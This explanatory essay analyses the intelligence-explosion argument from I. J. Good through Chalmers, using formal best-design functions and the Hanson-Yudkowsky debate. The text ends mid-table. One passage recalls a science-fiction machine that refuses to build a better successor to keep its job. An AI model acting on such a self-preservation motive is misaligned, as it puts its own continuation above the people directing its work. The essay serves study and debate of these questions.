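# If humans can build a machine smarter than themselves, can that machine build a smarter one? The a fortiori argument and its premises

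## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The a fortiori argument about machine intelligence starts from the premise that humans can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. That machine would be a better designer than they are, so it could build a machine more intelligent than itself. The same would hold for the new machine and each of its successors, until machines far exceeded any human. This series is called an intelligence explosion. Writers usually credit the argument to the British statistician I. J. Good, who gave it its best-known form in 1965.

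An a fortiori inference (the Latin means "from the stronger") goes from a harder case to an easier one. If a ten-year-old can lift a suitcase, then her father, who is stronger, can lift it too. This inference is safe because lifting depends on strength, but the same reasoning is unreliable when success depends on something else. For example, if the girl can crawl under a fence, it does not follow that her father can. In the argument about machines, humans are the weaker designers and the smarter machine is the stronger one, so the machine should be able to do what humans can. Anyone who makes this argument needs a reason to think that designing a mind depends on intelligence the way lifting a suitcase depends on strength.

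### Good's three versions

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) began as a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in New York State in December 1958. Nearly all of it is about the brain and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network proposed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In a couple of sentences near the end, Good argues that once engineers have a machine that is good enough, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur.

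Good does not say what the machine must be good enough for, but the only reading that fits is "good enough to design a better machine". On that reading the first step is true by stipulation, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that an explosion follows. A machine that can design one better machine might design exactly one, and Good gives no reason to expect more. He conjectures instead that no mechanical brain will be really useful until it comes close to a "critical size", so the time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones will be short. He seems not to have held this view firmly, since three years later he allowed that the world might have to settle for machines that were fantastically useful for information retrieval and had only a modicum of intelligence.

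That concession comes from *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an essay for an anthology of scientific speculation, in which Good argues from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but only the last million to develop the human form. He infers that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could do that, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a further small percentage increase in expense would bring them to "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An explosive development in science would follow, by which Good means, as he explains in a note, one far faster than has ever occurred before in any science.

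The 1962 version depends on the claim that intelligence is hard to achieve up to the human level and easy to increase just above it. Good's evidence is the evolutionary timetable, which is weak evidence because the time natural selection needed for a step shows how hard the step was for natural selection. Engineers work differently, as Good had pointed out in the lecture when he described evolution as wasteful and blind. It is also unclear whether the machine would be a better designer than the people who built it. A machine with Newton's gifts matches one of the cleverest humans who ever lived, and its builders already know how it works. Unless "and better" means much better than Newton, the baby Newton is one more brilliant member of the design team, and the a fortiori argument does not yet apply.

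The essay discusses what could go wrong more candidly than its successor does. Good considers whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and thinks it "odds on" that it does not. In a note, he wonders whether a brain, natural or artificial, might face insuperable problems of organisation beyond a certain number of neurons, as a business or a country can when it grows too large. He finds other explanations of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable. An editor of the anthology adds in brackets that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The later literature treats both doubts more mathematically.

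The third text, Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is the one usually quoted. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

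The argument depends mainly on the word "all" in the definition. A machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at design, so nobody can grant that such a machine exists and deny that it is the better designer. This improves on the 1959 and 1962 versions, but it shifts the difficulty to whether anyone can build a machine that fits the definition. A system far above humans in mathematics and languages but mediocre at designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent, and the argument would not apply to it. The definition also compares the machine with any one person, but large organisations produce computers, and a machine may outdo each engineer in a company without outdoing the company.

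Good again argues from cost that humans could build an ultraintelligent machine. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, then it was "fairly probable" that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. He gives no calculation for the factor of two, which is a bold guess given how much the definition of ultraintelligence demands.

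Good also saw that a machine able to design a better one might refuse to. In a science fiction story he recalls, a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. His answer, which also appears in the 1962 essay, is that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. Present-day writers call both routes "recursive self-improvement". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term both for AI systems that modify their own files and for those that build entirely new systems, whether the gains explode, merely speed up progress or soon fizzle out. This broad usage is helpful because it lets people agree that recursive self-improvement is under way while disagreeing about whether it will lead to an explosion. The same paper observes that Good leaves it implicit that the design process can repeat. Elsewhere in his paper,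 Good writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, but he never argues that each will outdo the one before.

### Chalmers's restatement

By the account of the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time, and most of the later discussion took place outside universities. Chalmers set out to give the argument a form that philosophers could attack. His paraphrase of Good has four steps:

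1. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best one that humans can design.
3. If humans designed it, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. Similar reasoning applies to that next machine, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines results.

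Chalmers makes the a fortiori step explicit between his first and second lines. Humans can build a machine of a certain intelligence, and that machine designs better than humans, so it can build a more intelligent one. Good had written only that the machine could design "even better machines", without saying better than what. He may have meant better than the machines humans design, but then the explosion does not follow immediately, because the new machine might still be less intelligent than its maker. If he meant better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, he assumed what he needed to show. In his third line, Chalmers tries to get from the first reading to the second.

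His fourth line also includes a condition that Good passed over quickly. A system may have the capacity to create intelligent systems and not use it. Chalmers calls anything that keeps a system from using this capacity a defeater, whether it is a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. The machine's reluctance in the science fiction story is a defeater.

Chalmers introduces three labels for the stages of the process. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond the human level. As a rough standard, Chalmers proposes that it be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

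As the labels show, the versions start from machines of different intelligence. Good's baby Newton is AI, at or near the border of AI+. His ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone at everything, is well past that border, so the 1965 argument starts from a machine that already has much of the intelligence the explosion was supposed to produce. Chalmers starts from AI+, which may exceed the cleverest human only slightly. Because he needs a larger increase from there, he adds a premise, the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He distinguishes this argument from one that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which machines shorten their own design cycle by designing faster processors.

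No version of the argument implies a date, but Good gave several. In the lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5. In the essay he named 1978, and Chalmers reports that the 1965 paper predicts an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. All these dates passed without one. This counts against Good's skill at forecasting the first machine, but not against his argument, which concerns what happens once such a machine exists. Researchers still take the argument seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, cites Good's paper alongside Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* of 1951.

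### Intelligence, design and the making of AI systems

All these versions assume that one system can have more intelligence than another. Chalmers explicitly assumes a measure that gives every system a value, and running the same thoughts faster does not raise that value. Critics reply that no single property deserves to be called intelligence, or that a concept that works among humans may not extend to machines. Chalmers's fallback is to drop the word and speak of some particular capacity, such as skill at programming, that helps a system create further systems with more of the same capacity. The step to a machine "more intelligent than its designer" requires only a way to rank systems, but a step to one "ten per cent more intelligent" or "far beyond human" also requires a scale, and no agreed scale covers mice, people and machines.

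Design ability, the capacity to produce intelligent machines, is distinct from intelligence. A chess program beats every human at chess but cannot design another chess program. General intelligence is presumably closer to design ability than chess skill is, but how close is an empirical question. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine obscures this question by including design ability.

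Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers little by little until the system does well at its tasks, such as predicting text or solving problems. Researchers can rarely predict from theory which design changes will help, so they train small models with and without a change and compare the results. Training, experiments and operating the finished system all require processing power, usually called compute.

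Good came surprisingly close to this picture. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement. He wrote that the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, would have to be found by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". The need for experiment bears on his own argument, because a cleverer designer may speculate and theorise better, but a given experiment still takes the same equipment and time.

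This process can produce a more intelligent system through better software or through more or better hardware. Better network layouts, training methods and other algorithms get more out of the same chips. If the system needs more chips or better ones, someone has to design, manufacture, house and power them. Good asked for both kinds of improvement in 1962, when he wanted the educated machine to design a successor that was larger and more economical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise lists chip designs and manufacturing processes alongside architectures and search algorithms as things AI systems could improve for the next generation.

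A clever designer could change software faster than hardware. An AI system can rewrite a training program from within the data centre, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. Chalmers judged in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes much of the current dispute as being about whether software improvements alone could drive an intelligence explosion, or whether a shortage of compute would hold it back.

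The argument depends on the answers to four questions. Does human success alone imply that the machine can go further, or only that it can repeat what humans did? Does greater intelligence make a machine better at design? Do returns diminish, so that each improvement takes more effort than the last and yields less? How many rounds of improvement do hardware and time allow?

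## What follows if humans can build a machine smarter than themselves?

Suppose humans have built a machine more intelligent than themselves. Whether it can build an even more intelligent one depends on how the quality of a design varies with the designer's intelligence. Let the best-design function, D(x), be the highest intelligence that a designer of intelligence x can give to a machine with stated resources. This function comes from Chalmers, who writes G′(x) for the highest value of some capacity G that x can give to a system it creates. D is the case in which G is intelligence.

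If the human level is 1, then D(1) is the intelligence of the best machine that humans can build, and the a fortiori argument is about the values of D for inputs above 1.

### From one better machine to the next

The argument needs three premises.

1. Humans can build a machine more intelligent than themselves: D(1) > 1.
2. They do build one. Its intelligence m is above 1 and no higher than D(1).
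3. With the same resources, a more intelligent designer can always build a more intelligent machine: if y > x, then D(y) > D(x). Mathematicians call such a function strictly increasing.

Since m is greater than 1 and D is strictly increasing, D(m) is greater than D(1). Humans built the machine, so D(1) is at least m. Therefore D(m) > D(1) ≥ m, so the machine can design one smarter than itself.

Suppose the machine builds a more intelligent successor, with intelligence n. Because the successor is more intelligent than its maker, D(n) > D(m). Because its maker built it, D(m) ≥ n. Hence D(n) > n, so the successor can also design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to every later machine in the series, so by induction each can design one better than itself.

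This makes the third step of Chalmers's paraphrase exact, and so closes the gap in Good's wording.

The derivation is valid, uses no numbers and no theory of how minds work, and holds on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. Two of its premises are hard to dispute once the first machine exists. Nobody can build a better machine than the best they can build, so m ≤ D(1) is true by definition, and if m is above 1 then D(1) must be as well. A critic who grants that humans have built the machine can therefore dispute only the premise that D is strictly increasing. The conclusion is only about what each machine is able to do, so a defeater can still stop the series. It also leaves open how much better each machine will be.

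### Three functions that agree about humans

Suppose humans build the best machine they can, it has an intelligence of 1.5, and each machine then builds the best successor it can. Here are three functions with D(1) = 1.5, and the machines that follow from each.

| Generation | Flat: D(x) = 1.5 | Levelling: D(x) = 1 + x/2 | Proportional: D(x) = 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (built by humans) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
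| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 3.375 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.9375 | 5.06 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.9998 | 129.7 |

If D is flat, the machine is exactly as good as its makers at designing machines, even if it surpasses them at everything else. The best machine it can build is therefore its own equal. The derivation does not apply in this case because it requires D to be strictly increasing.

The levelling function is strictly increasing, so the derivation applies in full and every machine in the series can design a better one. Yet no machine reaches 2, because the gains of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to only 1. D(2) = 2, so a designer at level 2 could only build its equal, and since weaker designers build weaker machines, every designer below 2 builds a machine below 2. For any increasing D, a series that starts below a level where D(x) = x cannot pass that level.

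*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes this point against the idea of a technological singularity, with nearly the same numbers. If each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, the system never more than doubles its intelligence. That limit assumes the first gain is half the starting level. In general, the gains add up to twice the first one, so a first gain of 0.1 from a starting level of 1 would never lead past 1.2. Chalmers allows for a similar case, in which a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded without end, those increases come to only about 21%.

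With the proportional function, each machine is half again as intelligent as its maker. The eleventh generation is 86.5 times as intelligent as a human, and the twelfth is more than 100 times as intelligent, which Chalmers gives as an example of what superintelligence might require. His proportionality thesis describes this kind of function. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to the 2016 paper, repeats a summary of Chalmers's argument that if each system can produce a slightly more capable one, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. The summary adds that the proof assumes the proportionality thesis. The proof needs some such assumption because, with the levelling function, each system also produces a slightly more capable one but none ever reaches superintelligence.

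In all three cases, the engineers set out to build the best machine they could and got one at 1.5. Their success fixes the value of D only at a point where the three functions agree, so it cannot show which function holds. Proving that there will always be a better machine does not help either, because that is also true of the levelling function, and it does not imply that any later machine will be far better.

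The engineers would learn more from further successes, but only to a limited extent. A second machine at 2.25 would rule out both the flat and the levelling function, but not a function that equals 1.5x for designers up to level 10 and 15 + (x − 10)/4 for designers above it. That function yields the same first six machines as the proportional one, the sixth being at about 11.4. The seventh is at 15.3 instead of 17.1, and no later machine reaches 17.

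Formal models that could help in choosing between such functions came late. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had formally modelled the prospect of smarter agencies producing even smarter ones. More recent models do so, and one bears directly on the bent function. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes research that becomes harder as capability x approaches a limit X. The outcome depends on the gain, which measures how strongly an advance in capability feeds into further progress, and on the rate at which the frontier hardens, which equals β/(X − x) for a positive constant β. Small advances are amplified while the gain is larger than the hardening rate. But the hardening rate grows without bound as x nears X and the gain does not, so the hardening rate must exceed the gain once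 x is close enough to X.

With the invented values X = 10, β = 2 and a constant gain of 0.5, the switch comes when x reaches 6. Researchers who measured the process at 3 would correctly find strong amplification, but their measurement would be a poor guide to what happens at 7. The paper does not treat X as a final ceiling, since a major advance in architecture or science could raise it. It calls the interval of amplification a runway, and amplification can begin whether the runway is long or short.

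All these numbers depend on the scale. If we relabel every level x in the levelling series as 1/(2 − x), humans stay at 1, while the machines at 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 move to 2, 4 and 8. The machines and their order are the same, but the series now doubles with every generation and has no upper bound. Chalmers makes the converse point that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough.

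That restriction is reasonable, but it means that we need to know what the machines can do, as well as the arithmetic, to tell whether a series explodes. If the hundredth machine in the levelling series solves problems that the second has no hope of solving, then labelling the limit 2 was misleading. The relabelled scale is misleading if the two machines are hard to tell apart in practice. The derivation from the three premises avoids this problem only because it never concludes that one machine is far smarter than another.

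### When the better designer is only as good

Strictly, an a fortiori inference shows only that the stronger party can do whatever the weaker party can do. In the suitcase example, the father can lift whatever his daughter can lift. That he can also lift a heavier suitcase is a further claim, though an uncontroversial one in this case. For designers, the strict inference gives D(y) ≥ D(x) whenever y > x. This makes D weakly increasing, which means that it never falls but may be flat in places.

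Weak increase is the easier premise to defend. A machine that surpasses its makers at every intellectual activity can presumably use the procedure they used, and so reach any design they could have reached. Weak increase gives D(m) ≥ D(1) ≥ m, so the machine can design one at least as intelligent as itself. It can design a more intelligent one only if D(m) > D(1) or D(1) > m. Strict increase would guarantee the first inequality, and the second holds whenever humans could have built a more intelligent machine than they did.

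Suppose that D is flat at 1.5 but the engineers run short of money and stop at a machine of 1.3. This machine is only as good a designer as they are, but it can still build a machine of 1.5, because they could have. An observer would see a machine design one smarter than itself, just as Good predicted. But the new machine can't build anything smarter than itself, so the series ends there.

This affects how to interpret the evidence, because engineers usually release a system when the budget or the deadline runs out, with known improvements still untried. The first time a machine designs a better one, it may therefore just be making improvements that its makers hadn't tried. That would be impressive and useful, but we should expect it even if D were completely flat. To show that D rises, the machine would have to produce a design that humans could not have reached with the same resources.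 That is much harder to establish, since nobody knows D(1). Researchers can only estimate it, for instance by letting a human team continue with the same budget and comparing the results.

Flat stretches are also less strange than they may sound. Once a program has completely solved checkers, no designer, however intelligent, can make one that plays it better. General intelligence differs from a board game, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if its upper limit were exactly the best that humans can build. Chalmers similarly answers the suggestion that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence by saying it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to it. But D can be flat even if intelligence has no ceiling, as long as extra intelligence over some range doesn't help in designing machines.

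### Other things equal

The derivation depends on the words "with stated resources" in the definition of D. It compares what the machine can design with what humans can design, which is fair only if the machine has at least the resources, data and time that its makers had. With less, a smarter machine may fail to design what they designed, just as a father with his arm in a sling may fail to lift the suitcase that his daughter lifted.

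Suppose that the best machine a designer can build has intelligence 1.5x√R, where x is the designer's intelligence, R is the resources available, and both equal 1 for the human team. With the same resources as the humans, a machine at 1.5 can build one at 2.25. With a quarter of them, it can only reach 1.125, which is worse than what its less intelligent makers achieved. It needs a little more than 44% of their resources to build a machine smarter than itself. The square root is invented, but whenever intelligence and resources both contribute to a design, a shortage of one can cancel an advantage in the other.

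*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) puts this dependence in a general form. In its model, how fast capability grows depends on current capability, on the supply of compute, data, energy and capital, and on a policy that covers how people allocate and deploy the system and what safety limits they set. The four resources also change over time, at rates that may depend on capability, so a machine could enlarge its own supply, for example by earning money and buying chips. It might well do so, but the argument then needs a new premise about economics, which human success in building the first machine does not support.

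The condition that the machine has the same resources as its makers is also harder to meet than it seems. Human designers think with their own brains, but an artificial designer runs on hardware that could otherwise train its successor, so a machine that inherits its makers' data centre may still have less of it available for training. If the first machine took ten years to build, the condition gives it ten years to build the next, and any claim that it needs only a week requires a separate argument. The condition must also hold at every later step. If each new machine costs more to build than the last, a fixed budget will stop the series however clever the designers become.

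Chalmers notes that it is unclear whether such a shortage is a defeater, which prevents the machine from using its capacity to build a successor, or whether a machine without resources never had that capacity. He thinks the choice matters little for his purposes. It is clearer, however, to count resources as part of D and keep the word "defeater" for things like disasters, bans and a lack of motive. Otherwise a defender of the argument can claim that it succeeds "absent defeaters" even if no machine could ever get the resources to build the next one.

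Whether a machine can build a smarter one may also depend on whether it has outside help. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) argues that, under idealised assumptions and for a certain theoretical type of intelligence, an AGI (a machine with general intelligence) cannot create a more intelligent AGI without such help. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives an informal version of the argument, which ranks machines by the computable ordinals they know. Ordinals are numbers that continue counting beyond all the finite ones, and a computable ordinal is one whose structure a program can work out. A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it creates and knows that the machine's mathematical beliefs are true. The designer can therefore find an ordinal larger than all those its creation knows, so it ranks above its creation.

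Collaboration avoids this problem. If two designers each write one part of the new machine and keep their code secret from each other, neither knows the whole machine, so neither can carry out the survey. Alexander compares the result with the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, according to which no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. Likewise, a line of AGIs must either end or include a member with more than one parent.

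This probably does not apply to real systems. If it did, a human team could succeed and its machine, working alone, could fail, because the two would be designing under different conditions. But engineers who train a neural network have no guarantee that its mathematical beliefs are true, and present-day networks certainly make mathematical mistakes. There is also no evident link between knowing large ordinals and being good at designing networks. Still, the proof shows that logic alone does not guarantee that an intelligent enough machine, left to itself, can build a better one, because there is a coherent measure, arguably a measure of intelligence, on which it never can.

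### A program that improves itself once

A machine that can improve itself does not necessarily change everything. Software engineers have had programs that can do this for decades. A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions that a processor can carry out. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the result runs faster while doing exactly the same job. Since a compiler is itself a program, engineers can run an optimising compiler on its own code.

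*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and Hanson, an economist, argued in late 2008 about whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly. In a post of 25 November, Yudkowsky considers a compiler that is run on its own code and produces a faster version of itself. When the faster version compiles the same code, it follows the same rules and makes the same choices as the original, so its output is identical to itself. The first run made the compiler faster but did not change which optimisations it can perform, so further runs bring no improvement and, in the terms used above, D is flat.

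Yudkowsky then objects to his own example. Some compilers might have so many possible optimisations to search through that they run out of time, so a faster version would search further in the same time and find more. Suppose that the first round makes the compiler 20% faster and, unrealistically, that the improvement is proportional to the amount of searching done. The second round then brings it to 24% above the original speed, the third brings it to 24.8%, and later rounds approach a limit of 25%.

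These figures follow from D(x) = 1 + 0.2x, which is the levelling function with 0.2 in place of one half. Here x is speed, and the original compiler has a speed of 1. For any function of the form 1 + kx with k below 1, the limit is 1/(1 − k), which gives 1.25 for the compiler and 2 for the earlier series. With k = 0.9 the limit would be 10. So knowing that improvements feed back into further improvements is not enough to predict how far they will go without also knowing how strong the feedback is.

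According to Yudkowsky, the compiler's improvements do not make it better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with defining recursive self-improvement so that a system qualifies only if it increases its capacity to improve, not merely its performance on tasks. The broader usage includes systems whose gains may soon stop, so a system could behave much like the compiler and still count. Readers of claims that an AI system is "improving itself" need to know which usage the writer has in mind.

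In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post in the debate, Yudkowsky compares the compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond for $10,000 and spends the $500 it pays him each year. The investment has raised his income once but will not raise it again. If he instead had $100,000 of bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, that sum would grow by 4% a year for as long as he kept reinvesting. Yudkowsky proposes to distinguish the two cases by giving the man an unexpected $10,000 and seeing whether his later earnings change. If he reinvests, he will permanently earn more, but if he has bought his single bond and stopped, he will just have more to spend. The equivalent test for a designer is to give it a better tool or a better mind than it could have made for itself, and see whether its next product improves. An ordinary optimising compiler fails this test, because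 it produces the same code however fast it runs.

Hanson replied that some loops of growth factors, each encouraging the next, do not produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky did not deny this. He answered that a process that feeds back into itself can be stuck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded, and that this is why self-optimising compilers do not explode. The two men were close on the logic but disagreed about which real projects would have a strong enough loop.

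Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better ones. The team produced remarkable things but never got far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky argued that the tools helped with the wrong part of the work. If struggling with the typewriter takes up only a tenth as much of a writer's effort as Engelbart supposed, a tool that should have made writers 20% more productive makes them 2% more productive, and the thinking that leads to the next tool goes no faster. Hanson objected that an office worker with modern computers is surely far more than 10% more productive than one without. Yudkowsky agreed that this is true for some tasks, but he was interested only in the part of the gain that goes into making better tools.

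Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, got further than the compiler. It used rules of thumb to solve problems, and it had other rules for inventing and revising rules, including themselves. For example, it began with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Its improvements reached the part of the system that made improvements, but the program still stalled because each round of changes led to too few new ones. Yudkowsky blames its lack of insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory, which Hanson found quite plausible. The case is also less clear than the compiler's because Lenat helped the program prune its rules, so some of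 the progress was his.

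## What must be added to get from a better machine to superintelligence?

The self-improving compiler kept getting faster but never became more than 25% faster, because each gain was a fifth of the one before. An argument for superintelligence therefore needs a premise about the size of the steps. Chalmers supplies one in his 2010 paper, within a longer argument that has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI (the equivalence premise).
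2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which surpasses every human (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence (the amplification premise).

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", and each allows plenty of time, centuries for the first and decades for each of the others. Anyone who grants that humans can build a machine smarter than themselves has in effect granted the first two. The reasons for those two still matter because they are quite different from the reason for the third and don't support it.

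### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that engineers could copy the brain. A brain emulation is a simulation of a brain's inner workings detailed enough to reproduce the person's behaviour at least roughly. If the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to simulate machines of that complexity, they will be able to produce a system as intelligent as a person. Some philosophers hold that such a simulation would not really understand anything. Chalmers avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, so a system that reliably produces the work of a brilliant engineer counts as being as intelligent as one.

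Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2012 he gave this argument a smaller role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if such planets are rare, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

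Chalmers relies on extendible methods for the step from AI to AI+. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same weakness, since once a simulation of an average brain is accurate, improving its accuracy only yields a more faithful copy of an average mind. Emulation might still help indirectly, for instance if many simulated researchers ran on fast hardware and looked for another method. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, as well as artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. He points out that nearly every program ever written could have been improved.

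That is a good reason to expect some improvement, but the extension premise requires improvement past the human level. A method that trains a machine to imitate people might improve until the imitation was perfect and then have nothing left to copy. An extendible method by definition yields more intelligent systems, so calling a method extendible at the human level already implies that it leads to AI+. An opponent could hold that the human ability to create intelligence stops exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds this possible but not very plausible, and the burden does seem to be on the opponent to explain why the limit should fall just there. The premise also requires only one small extension.

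### Steps of a minimum size

The amplification premise has to cover the whole distance from a machine slightly above the human level to one far above it. Chalmers writes AI₁ for the first AI+, AI₀ for its creator, and δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He then requires every later machine to beat its maker by at least that much. AIₙ₊₁ is a machine that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by δ or more. The argument is an induction:

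1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The first line is true by definition. Chalmers's definitions include a minimum step, which the derivation that used only a strictly increasing D lacks. At least one critic, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, overlooked it. He objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because no step may be smaller than δ. In the levelling example, where humans at 1 build a machine at 1.5, δ is 0.5. The best successor this machine can build is at 1.75, only 0.25 higher, so it does not count as an AI₂ and the numbering stops at AI₁.

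This answer is correct but settles little. It makes McDermott's series a counterexample to the second line of the induction instead of the third, and a definition gives no reason to believe the second line.

The second line rests on the proportionality thesis: if one designer is more intelligent than another by δ or more, it can create a machine that exceeds anything the other can create by δ or more. In terms of the best-design function, strict increase requires only that D(x + δ) be greater than D(x), by however little, while the thesis requires that D(x + δ) ≥ D(x) + δ. The added δ ensures that the series of ever better machines eventually passes every level of intelligence.

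Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. His evidence for it is a brief comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) considers this comparison too thin to support a claim about many generations of machines. Chalmers names three ways the thesis might fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

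He also considers a designer who proceeds by small changes and reaches a design that every small change makes worse, although much better designs exist. He thinks this is unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways that some small change will probably still improve it. A clever designer could also notice promising designs that are very different from the current one and go straight to them, which he calls "hill-leaping". These are fair replies to the worry about getting stuck, but they do not support the proportionality thesis. Having many ways to vary a mind makes it likely that some improvement exists, but the thesis is about how large the improvements are.

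### The proof without "intelligence"

For readers who doubt that general intelligence exists, Chalmers proves the result for any capacity on which we can compare systems. Let G measure such a capacity, for example skill at programming, and let G′(x), the counterpart of D(x), be the highest G that system x can give to a system it creates. Let H measure something we care about, such as the ability to solve scientific problems.

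He defines two ways in which one measure can follow another. G strictly tracks G′ if any system with more G than another has at least proportionately more G′. For example, if programming skill strictly tracks the skill a system can give its creations, a system that is 10% better at programming can give its creations at least 10% more skill. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, every system with enough G exceeds it. Loose tracking is a much weaker condition, since doubling H might take a thousandfold increase in G.

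G is self-amplifying if humans can create a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ among the systems that follow in the series. The proof is short:

1. Humans (AI₀) can create a system AI₁ with more G than they have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. AI₁ has δ times as much G as its makers, so by strict tracking it has at least δ times as much G′. That is, G′(AI₁) ≥ δG′(AI₀).
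3. Since humans can create AI₁, G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁). Hence G′(AI₁) ≥ δG(AI₁), and AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors. Absent defeaters, G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿG(AI₀), which passes any level as n grows.
5. Because G loosely tracks H, H passes any level too.

In this version δ is a ratio, whereas in the induction it was a difference.

The proof needs all the conditions. If humans could not build a machine smarter than themselves, proportionality would not help. For example, D(x) = 0.9x is proportional, but each machine is worse than its maker. Strict tracking keeps the ratio between one generation and the next from shrinking. Loose tracking links the result to other abilities worth having. Without it, machines might become very good at writing programs that write programs but remain mediocre at everything else.

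Chalmers sums this up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that the systems do what they are capable of. He sorts the possible obstacles in the same way, and considers it an open question how far machines' capacities will correlate. Many mental abilities correlate in people, but that pattern might not hold for systems with a different structure.

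The correlation can be indirect. It is enough that the capacity to create systems with H rises with G, even if H itself does not. Chalmers uses happiness as an example. Skill at design probably does not make a designer happy, but it may well help in creating happy systems. An explosion in design ability could then lead to an explosion in happiness if some designer wanted happy machines, though possibly in a side branch and not in the machines that go on to design the next generation.

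### How much proportionality is enough?

Strict tracking means that D(x)/x, the ratio of the best machine's intelligence to its maker's, never falls as the maker becomes more intelligent. The table gives this ratio for five best-design functions under which humans, at level 1, can build a machine at level 1.5. The last column shows how many generations it takes to reach 100 times the human level.

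| Function | D(x)/x at x = 1 | at x = 2 | at x = 10 | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: D(x) = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | never |
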